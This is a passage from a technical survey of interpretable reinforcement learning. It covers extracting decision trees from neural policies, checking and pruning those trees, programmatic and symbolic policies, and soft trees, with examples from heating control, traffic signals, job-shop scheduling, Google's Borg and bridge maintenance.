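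The weight is the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action. This is exactly the loss from a mistake when there are two actions, but with more actions it can exaggerate the importance of a state where only one is bad.

For the heat pump at 21 °C, the weight is 8 cents when the price is 10 and 12 cents when the price is 30. At 19 and 23 °C, the wrong action takes the room out of its comfort band, and the penalty makes the weight much larger. If the tree were limited to two leaves, VIPER would therefore produce the earlier surrogate, "heat only at 19 °C", which is the cheapest two-leaf controller.

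When a network produces action probabilities but no action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q(s,a). This gives the most weight to states where the network strongly prefers one action over another, which may not be the states where mistakes do the most harm.

### Why the closest copy can be the worse controller

Suppose a system visits 100 states equally often, whatever it does, and can take action X or Y in each. X is better by 0.1 in 90 of the states, and Y is better by 5 in the other 10. The network chooses the better action in every state, but the tree has only one leaf, so it must always take the same action.

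| Tree | Disagreements with the network | Fidelity | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 10 | 90% | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Always Y | 90 | 10% | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |

An ordinary fitting method counts disagreements with the network and chooses X. VIPER chooses Y because the states that favour Y have a total weight of 50, while those that favour X have a total weight of 9. Y is a much better controller than X, but it disagrees with the network nine times out of ten.

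Bastani and colleagues prove that the conflict can be even more extreme. Their example is essentially a corridor with a large prize through a door just before the left end and a very slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. An agent that always walks left matches this policy at every step but one, but it misses the door and wins nothing. It would win nearly the full amount by always walking right, even though that differs from the best policy almost everywhere.

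Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found the same conflict in trained agents, though they tested only games. They compared trees with two kinds of weighted sum, linear and logistic regression. For one network trained to land a simulated spacecraft, the tree agreed with the network in 78 percent of states but earned 46 percent of the network's return. Logistic regression agreed in 73 percent of states and earned 198 percent of the network's return. Linear regression was usually the worst of the three.

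Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the network. But a surrogate that gets twice the network's return must be behaving differently from it, so its high return is a reason not to use it as an explanation.

Wind farms pay imbalance costs when the power they deliver differs from what they had scheduled. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) combines records from Norther, a Belgian offshore farm, with a simulator of these costs. The trained network cut the costs by 93 percent. A readable policy extracted from it cut them by 82 percent, which was better than an extracted decision tree or the simple price threshold that companies often use. Replacing the network with the readable policy would therefore leave 18 percent of the costs in place,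 more than twice the 7 percent that remained with the network.

### Checking a tree and repairing it

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the lack of rigorous guarantees about how neural policies behave is still a major barrier to using them. Trees are easier to check. The thresholds along a path define a box of inputs, such as all temperatures between 20 and 22 °C with prices up to 20 cents, and every state in the box gets the same action, so a program can check the boxes one by one.

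A program can therefore calculate the smallest change that would alter an action. For each leaf with a different action, it finds the nearest point in that leaf's box, then keeps the closest of these points. For the heat pump at 21 °C and 10 cents, the candidates are a temperature just above 22 °C and a price just above 20 cents. Which is closer depends on how many cents count as much as a degree, which somebody has to decide. Bastani and colleagues did this calculation for their Pong tree in less than three seconds per state. On a neural network for the same game, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

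They also tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never lose a simplified version of Pong. The check found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. They added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. But the researchers could rule out other faults in the tree, which they had no way to do for the network.

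In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) applied extraction and checking to the heating and cooling of a simulated five-zone building. The controller they copied uses a neural network to predict how the room temperature will respond to different thermostat settings. Every 15 minutes, it tries out a thousand random sequences of settings on the network and applies the first setting of the best sequence. Because the search is random, the controller can make different choices in the same weather. At one moment in a test day, 15 °C and 22 °C each had a greater than 10 percent chance of being chosen.

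Such a controller has no single action in each state for a tree to copy, so An and colleagues ran the search many times per state and recorded the most frequent setting. The state consisted of the room temperature, the number of people, and four weather readings. Covering all combinations would have taken more than 400 hours of computing, so they drew states from past records and added small random changes. They then fitted a tree to the results without using VIPER's loop, so the tree never acted during training.

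They checked the tree against three requirements:

- If the room is too warm, the setting must be below the room temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the setting must be above the room temperature.
- If the room is comfortable, it must be likely enough to stay that way, with the building manager deciding how likely.

For the first two, a program worked out the box for each leaf, found the leaves that handle uncomfortable rooms, and checked their settings. It replaced any setting that failed with the middle of the comfort range. For the third, the researchers sampled many comfortable states and used the neural network to predict the next temperature.

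| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated chance of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Energy saved in January, extracted tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Energy saved in January, earlier learning controller | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

The savings are relative to the building's default controller. An and colleagues report that their method saved 68.4 percent more energy than the earlier learning controller did, which appears to be the average of a 15 percent gain in Pittsburgh and a 121 percent gain in Tucson. The tree saved an extra 20 kWh in Pittsburgh and 39 kWh in Tucson over the month. Comfort improved by 14.8 percent on average. The tree may have done better than its source partly because it always takes the most frequent choice, which removes the randomness of the search.

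All 88 corrections in Tucson were to leaves for rooms that were too cold, where the tree had chosen settings that would not have called for heat. The guarantee covers only the direction of the setting, so a room can still stay cold if the heater is too weak. The estimates of about 95 percent are even less certain because they rely on the same neural network that produced the tree's training examples. If the network is wrong about how the building warms up, the error carries over to both the tree and the check.

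### Trees small enough to read

Nobody could take in a tree with 1,646 leaves, although An and colleagues call their trees fully interpretable. Following even a single path through a tree that size typically means answering about eleven questions or more. Most of the leaves were probably unnecessary, because in their results the controller's performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples can't have more than 100 leaves.

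The size of the tree depends on the problem and the fitting method. Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a tree that played Pong perfectly when they used the weights, and 7,967 when they didn't. For a simulated running robot, they needed 9,757 nodes to get close to the network's score. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) limited VIPER to 16 leaves. At a simulated traffic junction with four inputs, the tree scored 28.2 and the network 29.8. In noughts and crosses, which has 27 inputs, the tree averaged 0.67 against a random opponent and the network averaged 0.98.

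Another approach is to grow a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with up to 1,024 leaves. They run the tree, count how often each node is used, and remove a batch of the least-used ones. They then run the smaller tree and accept the cut only if the tree passes what they call a non-inferiority test. If it fails, they halve the batch and try again. They record every accepted cut and its effect on reward for reviewers to see.

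In medicine, a non-inferiority test is a statistical test that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Here, the test only checks that the tree's average reward after a cut is at least a set minimum. That minimum depends on how much reward a single cut may lose and how low the reward may fall overall. Suppose the original tree has an average reward of 200, each cut may lower it by at most 10, and the floor is 160. Four cuts could then reduce the reward to 160, a fifth below the original, with the tree passing the test each time.

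Ringer and Tokic give their most detailed results for a version of the spacecraft-landing game. The 1,024-leaf tree earned 89.8 percent of the network's reward, and a pruned tree with 32 leaves earned 78.4 percent. But the results were erratic. A tree with 116 leaves earned 52.4 percent and one with 31 leaves earned 63.9 percent, so the good result at 32 may be partly luck. On the much easier task of balancing a pole on a cart, pruning reduced the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss. They tested only on standard benchmarks and measured readability only by counting leaves.

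Pruning branches by how often they are used is risky for equipment that must handle rare emergencies. A branch that protects pipes from freezing might be used only once in several winters. The minimum reward would keep that branch from being pruned only if the test runs included a freeze.

### Rules learned from an agent's records

People often explain their decisions with rules that describe a situation in familiar terms, such as "slow down if a car is crossing". A tree that compares coordinates with thresholds can't easily express such rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn them from the records of trained agents. A person first defines the vocabulary, for example "a vehicle is in the same lane" or "a good shelf lies to the north, one cell away". A program then searches for the shortest set of rules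 in that vocabulary that accounts for the recorded actions.

One test by Veronese and colleagues used a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch shelves. One of the rules was that a robot carrying nothing should move forward if a shelf ready for delivery is no more than one cell to the north. This rule is easy to understand and makes sense for the task. But the rules as a whole matched what the robots did only about 8 percent of the time early in training, and almost 30 percent at their peak. They matched even less often when the researchers applied them to larger warehouses.

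Even these figures overstate how well the rules match the robot's behavior, because the rules can allow several actions in the same state and the measure counts a match if the robot takes any of them. Rules for loading a shelf did much better than rules for moving, probably because a robot can reach the same place by many routes but has only one way to pick something up.

Veronese and colleagues use the rules mainly to study how agents change during training, and a partial match can be useful for that. But the warehouse rules would usually be wrong as reasons for a particular decision. An operator would also find them hard to reject, because they sound like what a sensible robot would do.

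### Where copying breaks down

A decision tree outputs an action for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. The trees for Pittsburgh and Tucson would still output a setting during a cold spell colder than any in the weather data, and operators would get no warning that nobody had compared the tree with the original controller in such conditions. VIPER's loop adds the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to into the training data, but it can't add a failed sensor or a burst pipe if the simulator never produces one.

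The tree's inputs also have to mean something to people. A question about the brightness of one pixel explains nothing, so Bastani and colleagues first converted the Pong screen into a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. Qian and colleagues instead used a network to compress game screens into 16 numbers. The first question in one of their trees is whether feature 13 is 0.81 or less, and nobody knows what feature 13 represents. They also cut the trees they display to three levels of questions, although the scores they report come from the full trees.

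Most industrial inputs have names, but there are far more of them. Google's cooling system, for example, has thousands of sensors. A tree that used only current inputs also could not reproduce the decisions of an agent with a memory, such as Royal Bank of Canada's. Adding the memory as an input would again give the tree numbers without names.

Trees whose leaves each hold one fixed action also work poorly for some machines. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a network that balanced a pole on a simulated cart by varying the force smoothly. The tree copied from it had only a few levels of force and switched rapidly between them, so the pole rocked back and forth without falling. The copy was a success if judged by whether the pole stayed up, but switching a real compressor or valve this way could wear it out.

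A copy also depends on the quality of the network. In one navigation task, Vos and Verwer found that both the network and the VIPER tree scored zero, while a tree trained directly from reward scored 49. If the network is continually updated, as Lyft's driver values are, engineers have to extract and check a new tree each time.

### A tree in charge and a tree alongside

If a tree replaces the network, the tree becomes the procedure "actually applied", in the words of the Court of Justice. The path to a leaf then gives the true conditions for the action. Anyone who has the inputs and the right version of the tree can repeat the decision by hand.

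If the network still makes the decisions, the tree can be wrong about any given one. A company could reduce this risk by running both and using the tree's explanation only when they choose the same action, but they might do so for different reasons. In a simulated power grid, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tested which inputs mattered by shuffling the values of each one. Trees extracted from a network sometimes relied on different inputs than the network did, while controlling the grid as well or better. This doesn't matter if the tree runs the grid, but if it is only used to explain the network, operators could watch the wrong power line.

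The shape of a surrogate can also mislead people. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) presents trees for agents that charge and discharge a battery, and treats one tree's greater depth as a sign that the agent's decisions are more complex. That may be true, but a tree can also be deep because its splits fit the policy poorly. For example, a network might heat whenever the price is below some multiple of the difference between 23 °C and the room temperature. That rule can be written in one line, but a tree can only approximate it with many separate thresholds on price and temperature.

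*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a tree with DAgger and then bases a written explanation on it, so errors in the tree can carry over into the text.

The two uses therefore meet the six requirements to very different degrees:

| Requirement | Tree replaces the network | Tree only explains the network |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | Yes, as the conditions along a path | Only where the two agree, and perhaps not the network's reasons |
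| What change would alter it | Yes, by calculation | A suggestion, which engineers must test on the network |
| General behaviour known before use | Yes for small trees; for large ones, only the properties checked | Approximately, over the states sampled |
| Known limits | Partly, through checks and failed cases | No, because checks on the tree don't cover the network |
| A checkable record | Yes, with the inputs and the tree's version | No, the record must come from the network |
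| Understanding enough to override | Partly | Weakly |

Replacing the network with the tree is clearly better for explanation, but it is uncommon in practice. None of the live systems described earlier runs on an extracted tree, as far as their owners have disclosed. The studies in this section used simulation, and the wind farm study combined it with real records.

Even when the tree controls the system, it gives operators only part of what they need to decide whether to override it. A path through the tree, like the heat pump's table, lists the conditions for an action but not the expected gain. When the network provides action values, VIPER can calculate this gain for every state in its records, but it uses the results only to weight the training examples and doesn't store them in the tree. An engineer could add the average gain to each leaf for operators to see. These averages would be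 slightly wrong once the tree took over, because they are calculated as if the network made all later decisions.

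## Strategies written as formulas or short programs

A policy can also be an equation or a few lines of code. The heat pump's policy fits on one line:

heat if 10 × (23 − temperature) − price > 0

At 19 °C the first term is 40, which exceeds both prices, so the pump runs. At 21 °C it is 20, which exceeds only the low price, so the pump runs only when the price is low. At 23 °C it is zero, so the pump stays off. The formula therefore matches all six rows of the table. It combines two inputs in a single condition, whereas the decision trees described earlier compare one input at a time.

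Researchers call such policies *programmatic*, or *symbolic* when they consist of a single equation. The program usually controls the system directly, so it is the policy itself rather than a surrogate. Finding a good program is the hard part. Training improves a neural network through many slight changes to its weights, but a plus sign cannot be changed gradually into a minus sign, nor one instruction into two.

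### Breeding equations

An early solution came from work on industrial plants such as gas and wind turbines. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, argue that engineers are more likely to use a learned controller if they can understand it. Trying out bad policies on a running turbine would be dangerous, so their method needs only recorded data:

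1. Train neural networks on the records to predict what each action leads to.
2. Generate a population of random equations from the inputs, constants and basic operations.
3. Let each equation control the predicted plant from a fixed set of starting states, and calculate its return.
4. Keep the best equations, swap parts between pairs of them, adjust some constants, add new random equations, and go back to step 3.

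After 1,000 generations, the method returns the best equation it has found at each level of complexity. Every input, constant, addition, subtraction and multiplication counts as 1, a division as 2 and an "if" as 5. The heat pump's expression has a complexity of 7.

One test problem was a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which has to rock back and forth to gain speed. An equation of complexity 1 solved it by always pushing in the direction the car was already moving. Balancing a pole on a cart required more complex equations. On the predicted dynamics, equations with a complexity of 13 or higher scored within about 2 percent of a neural network, which would have a complexity of 2,471 if written as an equation. When Hein and colleagues tested both on the benchmark's true dynamics, typical equations with a complexity of 11 or more beat the network. The network had apparently learned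 to exploit errors in the predictions, which the simple equations were less able to do.

They also evolved equations to imitate the network's actions. These equations did about as well on the hill task but were worse and more erratic on the cart task, so here too, copying a good policy was a poor way to get a good readable one.

*GPLight+* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) uses genetic programming to produce equations that score how urgently each part of a junction needs a green light.

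### Programs for traffic lights

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues searched for programs rather than equations. They defined a small programming language and looked for a program in it that behaved like a trained network. They set the program's numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try.

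In *π-Light*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that imitating a network may prevent a program from surpassing it, and that the earlier work relied on fixed templates. Their method learns traffic-signal programs from scratch. The program calculates a priority for each pair of incoming and outgoing lanes at a junction. A fixed outer routine then adds the priorities of the lane pairs that would get a green light together, and gives the green to the group with the highest total.

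A program in this language can only add or subtract vehicle counts, multiply them by constants, and put instructions inside an "if". The counts are the number of vehicles on a lane, the number waiting, and the number within some distance of the junction. A program can't multiply two counts, partly because the result may have no practical meaning. The search starts with an empty program and extends it one step at a time, testing each version in a traffic simulator. It returns most often to versions that gave short travel times but also tries ones it has explored less. To keep the programs readable, Gu and colleagues allow at most six elements in a sequence and two levels of nesting.

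For one junction in Hangzhou, the search found a program equivalent to this:

```
priority = waiting vehicles, incoming lane
         + vehicles within 150 m, incoming lane
if the outgoing lane holds more than 12 vehicles:
    subtract the number of vehicles on the outgoing lane
```

A traffic engineer can check this program in a minute and will notice two odd things. A car waiting within 150 metres counts twice, and the priority drops abruptly to 0 when the outgoing lane has more than 12 cars. For example, if 5 cars are waiting and 8 are within 150 metres, the priority is 13 with 12 cars on the outgoing lane and 0 with 13. An engineer could smooth out this drop before installing the program, which would be much harder with a network.

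The table gives average travel times in seconds from simulations based on real road networks and recorded traffic. MaxPressure is a hand-written rule that favours movements with many more cars on the incoming lanes than on the outgoing ones.

| City | MaxPressure | Best neural network | π-Light | π-Light trained only in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 261 | 248 | 231 | 240 |
| Jinan | 340 | 295 | 275 | 278 |
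| Los Angeles | 588 | 490 | 437 | 478 |
| Manhattan | 316 | 196 | 204 | 209 |

The most impressive results are in the last column, where a program trained at a single junction in Hangzhou worked almost as well in Jinan and Manhattan as programs trained locally. MPLight, the best network in Jinan, took 1,241 seconds there when trained in Hangzhou. Gu and colleagues suggest that a short program has too few parameters to fit the quirks of one place.

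Short programs also suit the cheap electronics in roadside cabinets. The researchers calculate that the programs could run on microcontrollers with as little as 512 bytes of memory, without the compression a neural network might need, but they report no tests at a real junction.

### Choosing among a factory's own rules

In a job shop, each job passes through several machines in a set order, and the aim is to finish the whole batch as soon as possible. Many factories choose the next job with a simple dispatching rule, such as taking the job whose next operation is shortest. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) introduces ProRL, a method that learns when to use each of five such rules.

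ProRL first reduces the state of the factory to five named concepts, each a number from 0 to 1:

| Concept | Calculation |
|---|---|
| LD, machine load balance | (highest machine load − lowest) ÷ highest |
| AM, available machines | free machines ÷ all machines |
| AO, available operations | available operations ÷ all operations |
| JD, job time balance | (most time remaining on any job − least) ÷ most |
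| ST, operation time balance | (longest unscheduled operation − shortest) ÷ longest |

One of the programs it learned amounts to this:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
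```

Suppose half the machines are free, a fifth of the operations are available, LD and JD are both 0.5, and ST is 0.9. The first sum is −0.86 and the second is 0.19, so the program takes the job with the fewest operations remaining. If ST were below about 0.43, the first sum would be positive and the program would take the job with the most work remaining.

To find such programs, ProRL makes several random changes to its current program, tunes the numbers in each version by Bayesian optimisation, and keeps the best. No network guides the search. Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of 4 because people struggle to read large ones.

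They tested ProRL on standard sets of scheduling problems. The figures show how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing among the rules | ProRL | Best neural scheduler | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
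| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The neural schedulers in the fifth column assign operations directly instead of choosing among rules. They beat ProRL on all but the largest problems, and the conventional solver did better still. ProRL's clearest advantage is over the network that chose from the same five rules. That network received a reward only after finishing the whole schedule, which made it hard to learn the value of earlier choices. ProRL scores whole programs by their final result, so the delayed reward matters less.

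But ProRL learned a new program for every problem, taking about 22 minutes on average. A factory that used it this way would have new conditions and numbers for each batch of orders. Operators would have to read each new program or trust it without reading it.

### Forcing a mixture to become one program

A search that keeps only each program's final score ignores much of what happened during the trial. Gradient training, the usual way to train neural networks, learns from every step but needs a policy that can change smoothly. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) obtains such a policy by training many programs at once.

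The mixture contains every program structure the language allows, up to a maximum depth. Each structure has a probability, and the policy averages the structures' choices using those probabilities as weights. Each "if" becomes a gradual switch, so a condition with a value just above zero gives its first branch only slightly more than half the weight. Training can then adjust the probabilities and the numbers inside the conditions together.

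People can't read a mixture of programs, so it eventually has to be reduced to one. An earlier method, π-PRL, trained the mixture first and then kept only the most likely program. In a maze task for a simulated walking robot, the mixture scored 363, but the program taken from it scored −506. Further training raised the program's score only to −224, because much of the mixture's performance had come from the discarded branches.

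DiPRL instead penalises the mixture during training for being spread out. It measures the spread by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of structure i. Suppose three structures have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The entropy is 0.90, and keeping only the first would discard 40 percent of the policy. At 98, 1 and 1 percent, the entropy is 0.11 and the loss is 2 percent. The researchers prove that the discarded share can never exceed the entropy, so pushing the entropy close to zero makes the final choice nearly harmless. The strength of the penalty adjusts itself during training, because a strong penalty at the start can make the mixture settle on a poor program.

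In the maze, DiPRL's program scored 220, far better than −224 but well below the 363 of the unreadable mixture. In a puzzle with a key and a door, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.97 for a neural network and 0.55 for a tree that VIPER extracted from the network. In the task with the weak car and the hill, VIPER's tree did slightly better than DiPRL. All these results come from simulated benchmarks, with three training runs each.

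DiPRL's program for balancing a pole on a cart has a single condition, based on a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The angle's weight (6.6) is about 21 times the position's (0.31), but the weights don't measure relative importance because the two inputs have different units and ranges.

### Code found by a language model

Google uses a short formula of this kind throughout its data centres, but it did not come from a reinforcement learning agent. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the formula had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It helps Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines, to avoid leaving processors idle on machines that have run out of memory. Each machine that could take a job gets the score

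−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use and m is the same share for memory. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c and m are equal. If a job would use 20 percent of both resources on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. If it would use 10 percent of the processors and 40 percent of the memory on another, that one scores −4.75. The formula therefore favours machines with plenty of room where the job would use both resources evenly.

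AlphaEvolve, the system that found the formula, uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Here it started from the formula Borg already used and tested new versions in a simulator with records of past workloads. Google's engineers then checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and installed it everywhere. The formula is fixed code that does not learn while it runs, and it was not extracted from a trained policy.

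Google preferred this to a deep reinforcement learning solution because the code performed better and because engineers can more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. Readability influenced the design of this large live system, as it did with Lyft's matching software. Borg also limits the damage a bad formula could do by applying it only to machines that it has already found able to run the job.

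Google has since extended the approach. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that its system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache and improved how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data.

Language models can also search for programs that copy a trained agent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, do this for five kinds of network that control traffic signals. A language model proposes formulas that score each signal phase (a set of traffic movements that get a green light together). Software then rejects formulas that break basic principles, for example by lowering a phase's score when its traffic grows. For each junction, the method also adds a fixed number to each phase's score to bring the formula's choices closer to the network's.

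They tried rewarding the search for different things. The averages over 175 simulated tasks show the same conflict between fidelity and performance as the extracted trees did:

| What the search rewarded | Fidelity | Travel time compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network | 68% | 14% longer |
| Both | 64% | 8% shorter |
| Short travel times | 55% | 13% shorter |

Even when the search rewarded only agreement, the formulas chose differently from the network almost a third of the time.

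### What people can learn from readable code

Programs, like trees, are only as clear as their inputs. Hein and colleagues also used an industrial benchmark in which the controller needs 30 past readings of six quantities, or 180 inputs. A short equation that multiplied the "shift" 14 steps ago by the "fatigue" 3 steps ago would be easy to calculate, but few engineers could say what it meant.

A familiar but misleading name can be worse than an obscure one. ProRL's "machine load balance" is 0 when the loads are perfectly balanced and close to 1 when they are very uneven, so an operator who trusted the name would read the condition backwards. In Google's code, the variables for c and m have names ending in "residual", which suggests leftover capacity. Someone who read them that way would think the formula prefers nearly full machines, when it prefers machines with plenty of room.

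The numbers in a program can also seem more meaningful than they are. In the heat pump's formula, any number between 7.5 and 15 would produce the same six actions as the 10, so the 10 can't be read as the household's price for a degree of warmth. The same doubt applies to the threshold of 12 vehicles in Hangzhou. Gu and colleagues spent only 4 to 10 trials tuning the numbers in each program, so a threshold of 10 or 15 might have worked as well. At another Hangzhou junction, the method of Xie and colleagues added 0.42 to the scores of two phases and subtracted 0.34 from another. These numbers helped the formula agree with the network, but a traffic engineer can't tell from them why one road should be favoured over another.

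Longer programs can get more reward but are harder to read. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the greatest possible loss from using a program instead of the best policy shrinks by a constant factor with each extra level of depth. If that factor is one half, adding a fourth level halves the greatest possible loss but increases a full program from 7 conditions to 15. With six numbers in each condition, that is 90 numbers to read. The trade-off isn't always this steep, since Hein and colleagues' equations for the cart were already close to the network's score at a complexity of 13.

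Like a tree, a program doesn't state why its actions work. Engineers can guess that the Hangzhou program subtracts vehicles on the outgoing lane because cars can't leave a junction if the road ahead is full. But they are relying on their own knowledge of traffic, and the program contains no travel times that would confirm the guess. *SignalClaw* (2026), which uses a language model to write readable signal rules, acknowledges that reinforcement learning is better at crediting actions for their later effects. It suggests future rules that would include part of their own justification by mentioning those effects, such as "if clearing this queue now prevents upstream spillback in 30 s".

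The studies of ProRL and DiPRL did not test whether people understand the programs. Hu and colleagues warn that people may trust a policy too much because its code is readable, even if nobody has checked how it behaves. They also had a language model translate a ProRL program into prose, which might help people who can't read code.

### How programs meet the six requirements

A program that controls the system shows the reasons for a single decision and what change would alter it, as a decision tree that controls the system does. In the factory example, an ST below 0.43 would have changed the decision. An affected person would still need someone to explain ST in ordinary language.

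For a decision to be checkable later, the record must again include the inputs and the exact version of the formula or program in use. For ProRL, that would mean storing a separate program for each batch.

People can learn a program's general behaviour before use by reading it, if it is as short as the one for Hangzhou. For programs with dozens of numbers, they have to rely on tests, as they do with large trees. They also need tests to find a program's limits, although reading a short program can reveal some that tests miss. If the sensors on an incoming lane failed and reported no vehicles, the Hangzhou program would never give that lane a priority above zero, however long the queue became. An engineer can see this from the code and add a minimum green time, but can't tell from the code what kinds of traffic the designers left out of their simulations.

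A program, like a tree, does not give the expected gain, which operators need when deciding whether to override it. But they can change a rule and measure the effect in the simulator. Raising the threshold from 12 vehicles to 20 and running the simulator again would show how many seconds of travel time, if any, the original threshold saves.

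## Agents built so that their own workings can be read

The methods above mostly produce a readable policy by copying a finished network or by testing many candidate programs. Engineers can instead give the agent a readable structure from the start and train that structure on reward. Lyft's weighted sum for driver values is one example already in use, but most attempts are still research.

### Trees with soft splits

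A *soft tree* is a decision tree with gradual switches like those in DiPRL's programs. Each node calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and passes a share of the decision to its right branch:

share to the right = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and T, the temperature, sets how sharp the split is. The share of the decision that doesn't go right goes left. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree averages these probabilities, weighting each leaf by the share that reaches it. The shares change smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust the whole tree a little at a time.

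The heat pump needs only one node, with a right leaf that turns the pump on and a left leaf that keeps it off. The formula from the previous section gives z = 230 − 10 × temperature − price. At 21 °C and 10 cents, z is 10. If T is also 10, the pump heats with a probability of 73 percent. At the same temperature and 30 cents, z is −10 and the probability is 27 percent.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues trained soft decision trees while the agent was acting. They recommend policy-gradient training, which directly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. In a small example with four states, a tree that learned action values could get stuck at any of five threshold settings, only one of which was the best. A tree trained with policy gradients could settle at only one setting,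 which was very close to the best.

### What hardening can change

A soft tree is hard to read because every leaf contributes to every decision. After training, engineers therefore *harden* it by replacing each share with a yes or no and giving each leaf a single action. The smallest change keeps the weighted sum and tests only whether z is above zero. The heat pump then always heats at 21 °C and 10 cents and never at 30 cents, as in its table.

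Silva and colleagues go further. They want each node of the tree to compare one input with one threshold, so they keep only the input with the largest weight. For the heat pump that is temperature, with a weight of 10 against 1 for price. The node then tests only whether the room is below 23 °C, so the pump now also heats at 21 °C when electricity is expensive. If the engineers had measured the price in euros, its weight would have been 100 and the node would have tested only whether electricity cost less than €2.30. Because it always does, the pump would heat all the time. Rescaling the inputs to a common range removes the dependence on units, but the node still loses an input needed for the decision.

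Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much performance soft trees lose on standard benchmarks when they are hardened. In balancing a pole on a cart, soft trees scored 500 and their hardened versions 128. In holding a pendulum upright, where scores closer to zero are better, hardening lowered the score from −310 to −1,343.

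Much of this loss is avoidable. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, keep the weighted sums and lower T gradually during training, so that the splits are almost yes-or-no by the end. They first tried this on artificial data, where a tree had to sort points into four classes:

| T during training | Accuracy of the soft tree | Accuracy after hardening |
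|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 90.4% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 throughout | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| Falling from 1 to 0.01 | 91.9% | 91.8% |

If a tree's splits are sharp from the start, the tree loses little when they are hardened, but it learns badly because small changes in the weights hardly change its output.

### A bridge policy with one question

Moayyedi and Yang then trained a soft tree on reward to plan the upkeep of simulated steel bridges. Each year, the agent sees what share of a bridge's girders is in each of four conditions, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). It chooses among doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement. The reward subtracts the cost of the work and the expected cost of a failure. The starting conditions come from a distribution fitted to records of 222 bridges in Oregon, though they include a larger share of badly worn girders than the real bridges have.

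The tree began with 1,023 decision nodes. During training, a *sparsity penalty* proportional to the total size of the weights pushed most of them towards zero. The researchers then removed nodes without meaningful weights, paths that no bridge could follow, and splits with the same action on both sides. One decision node and two leaves remained:

```
if 5.72 × (share in condition 1) − 0.663 × (share in condition 2) − 3.88 ≤ 0:
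    repair
else:
    maintenance
```

The average lifetime cost, in arbitrary units, was 1,541 for a neural network, 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,594 for the final tree, so the final tree's cost was about 3.5 percent higher than the network's. Making the penalty ten times stronger raised the soft tree's cost to 3,754, while making it ten times weaker left the cost almost unchanged at 1,582. In a second test, the final tree's cost was 1,591, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for two conventional methods that also produce readable rules.

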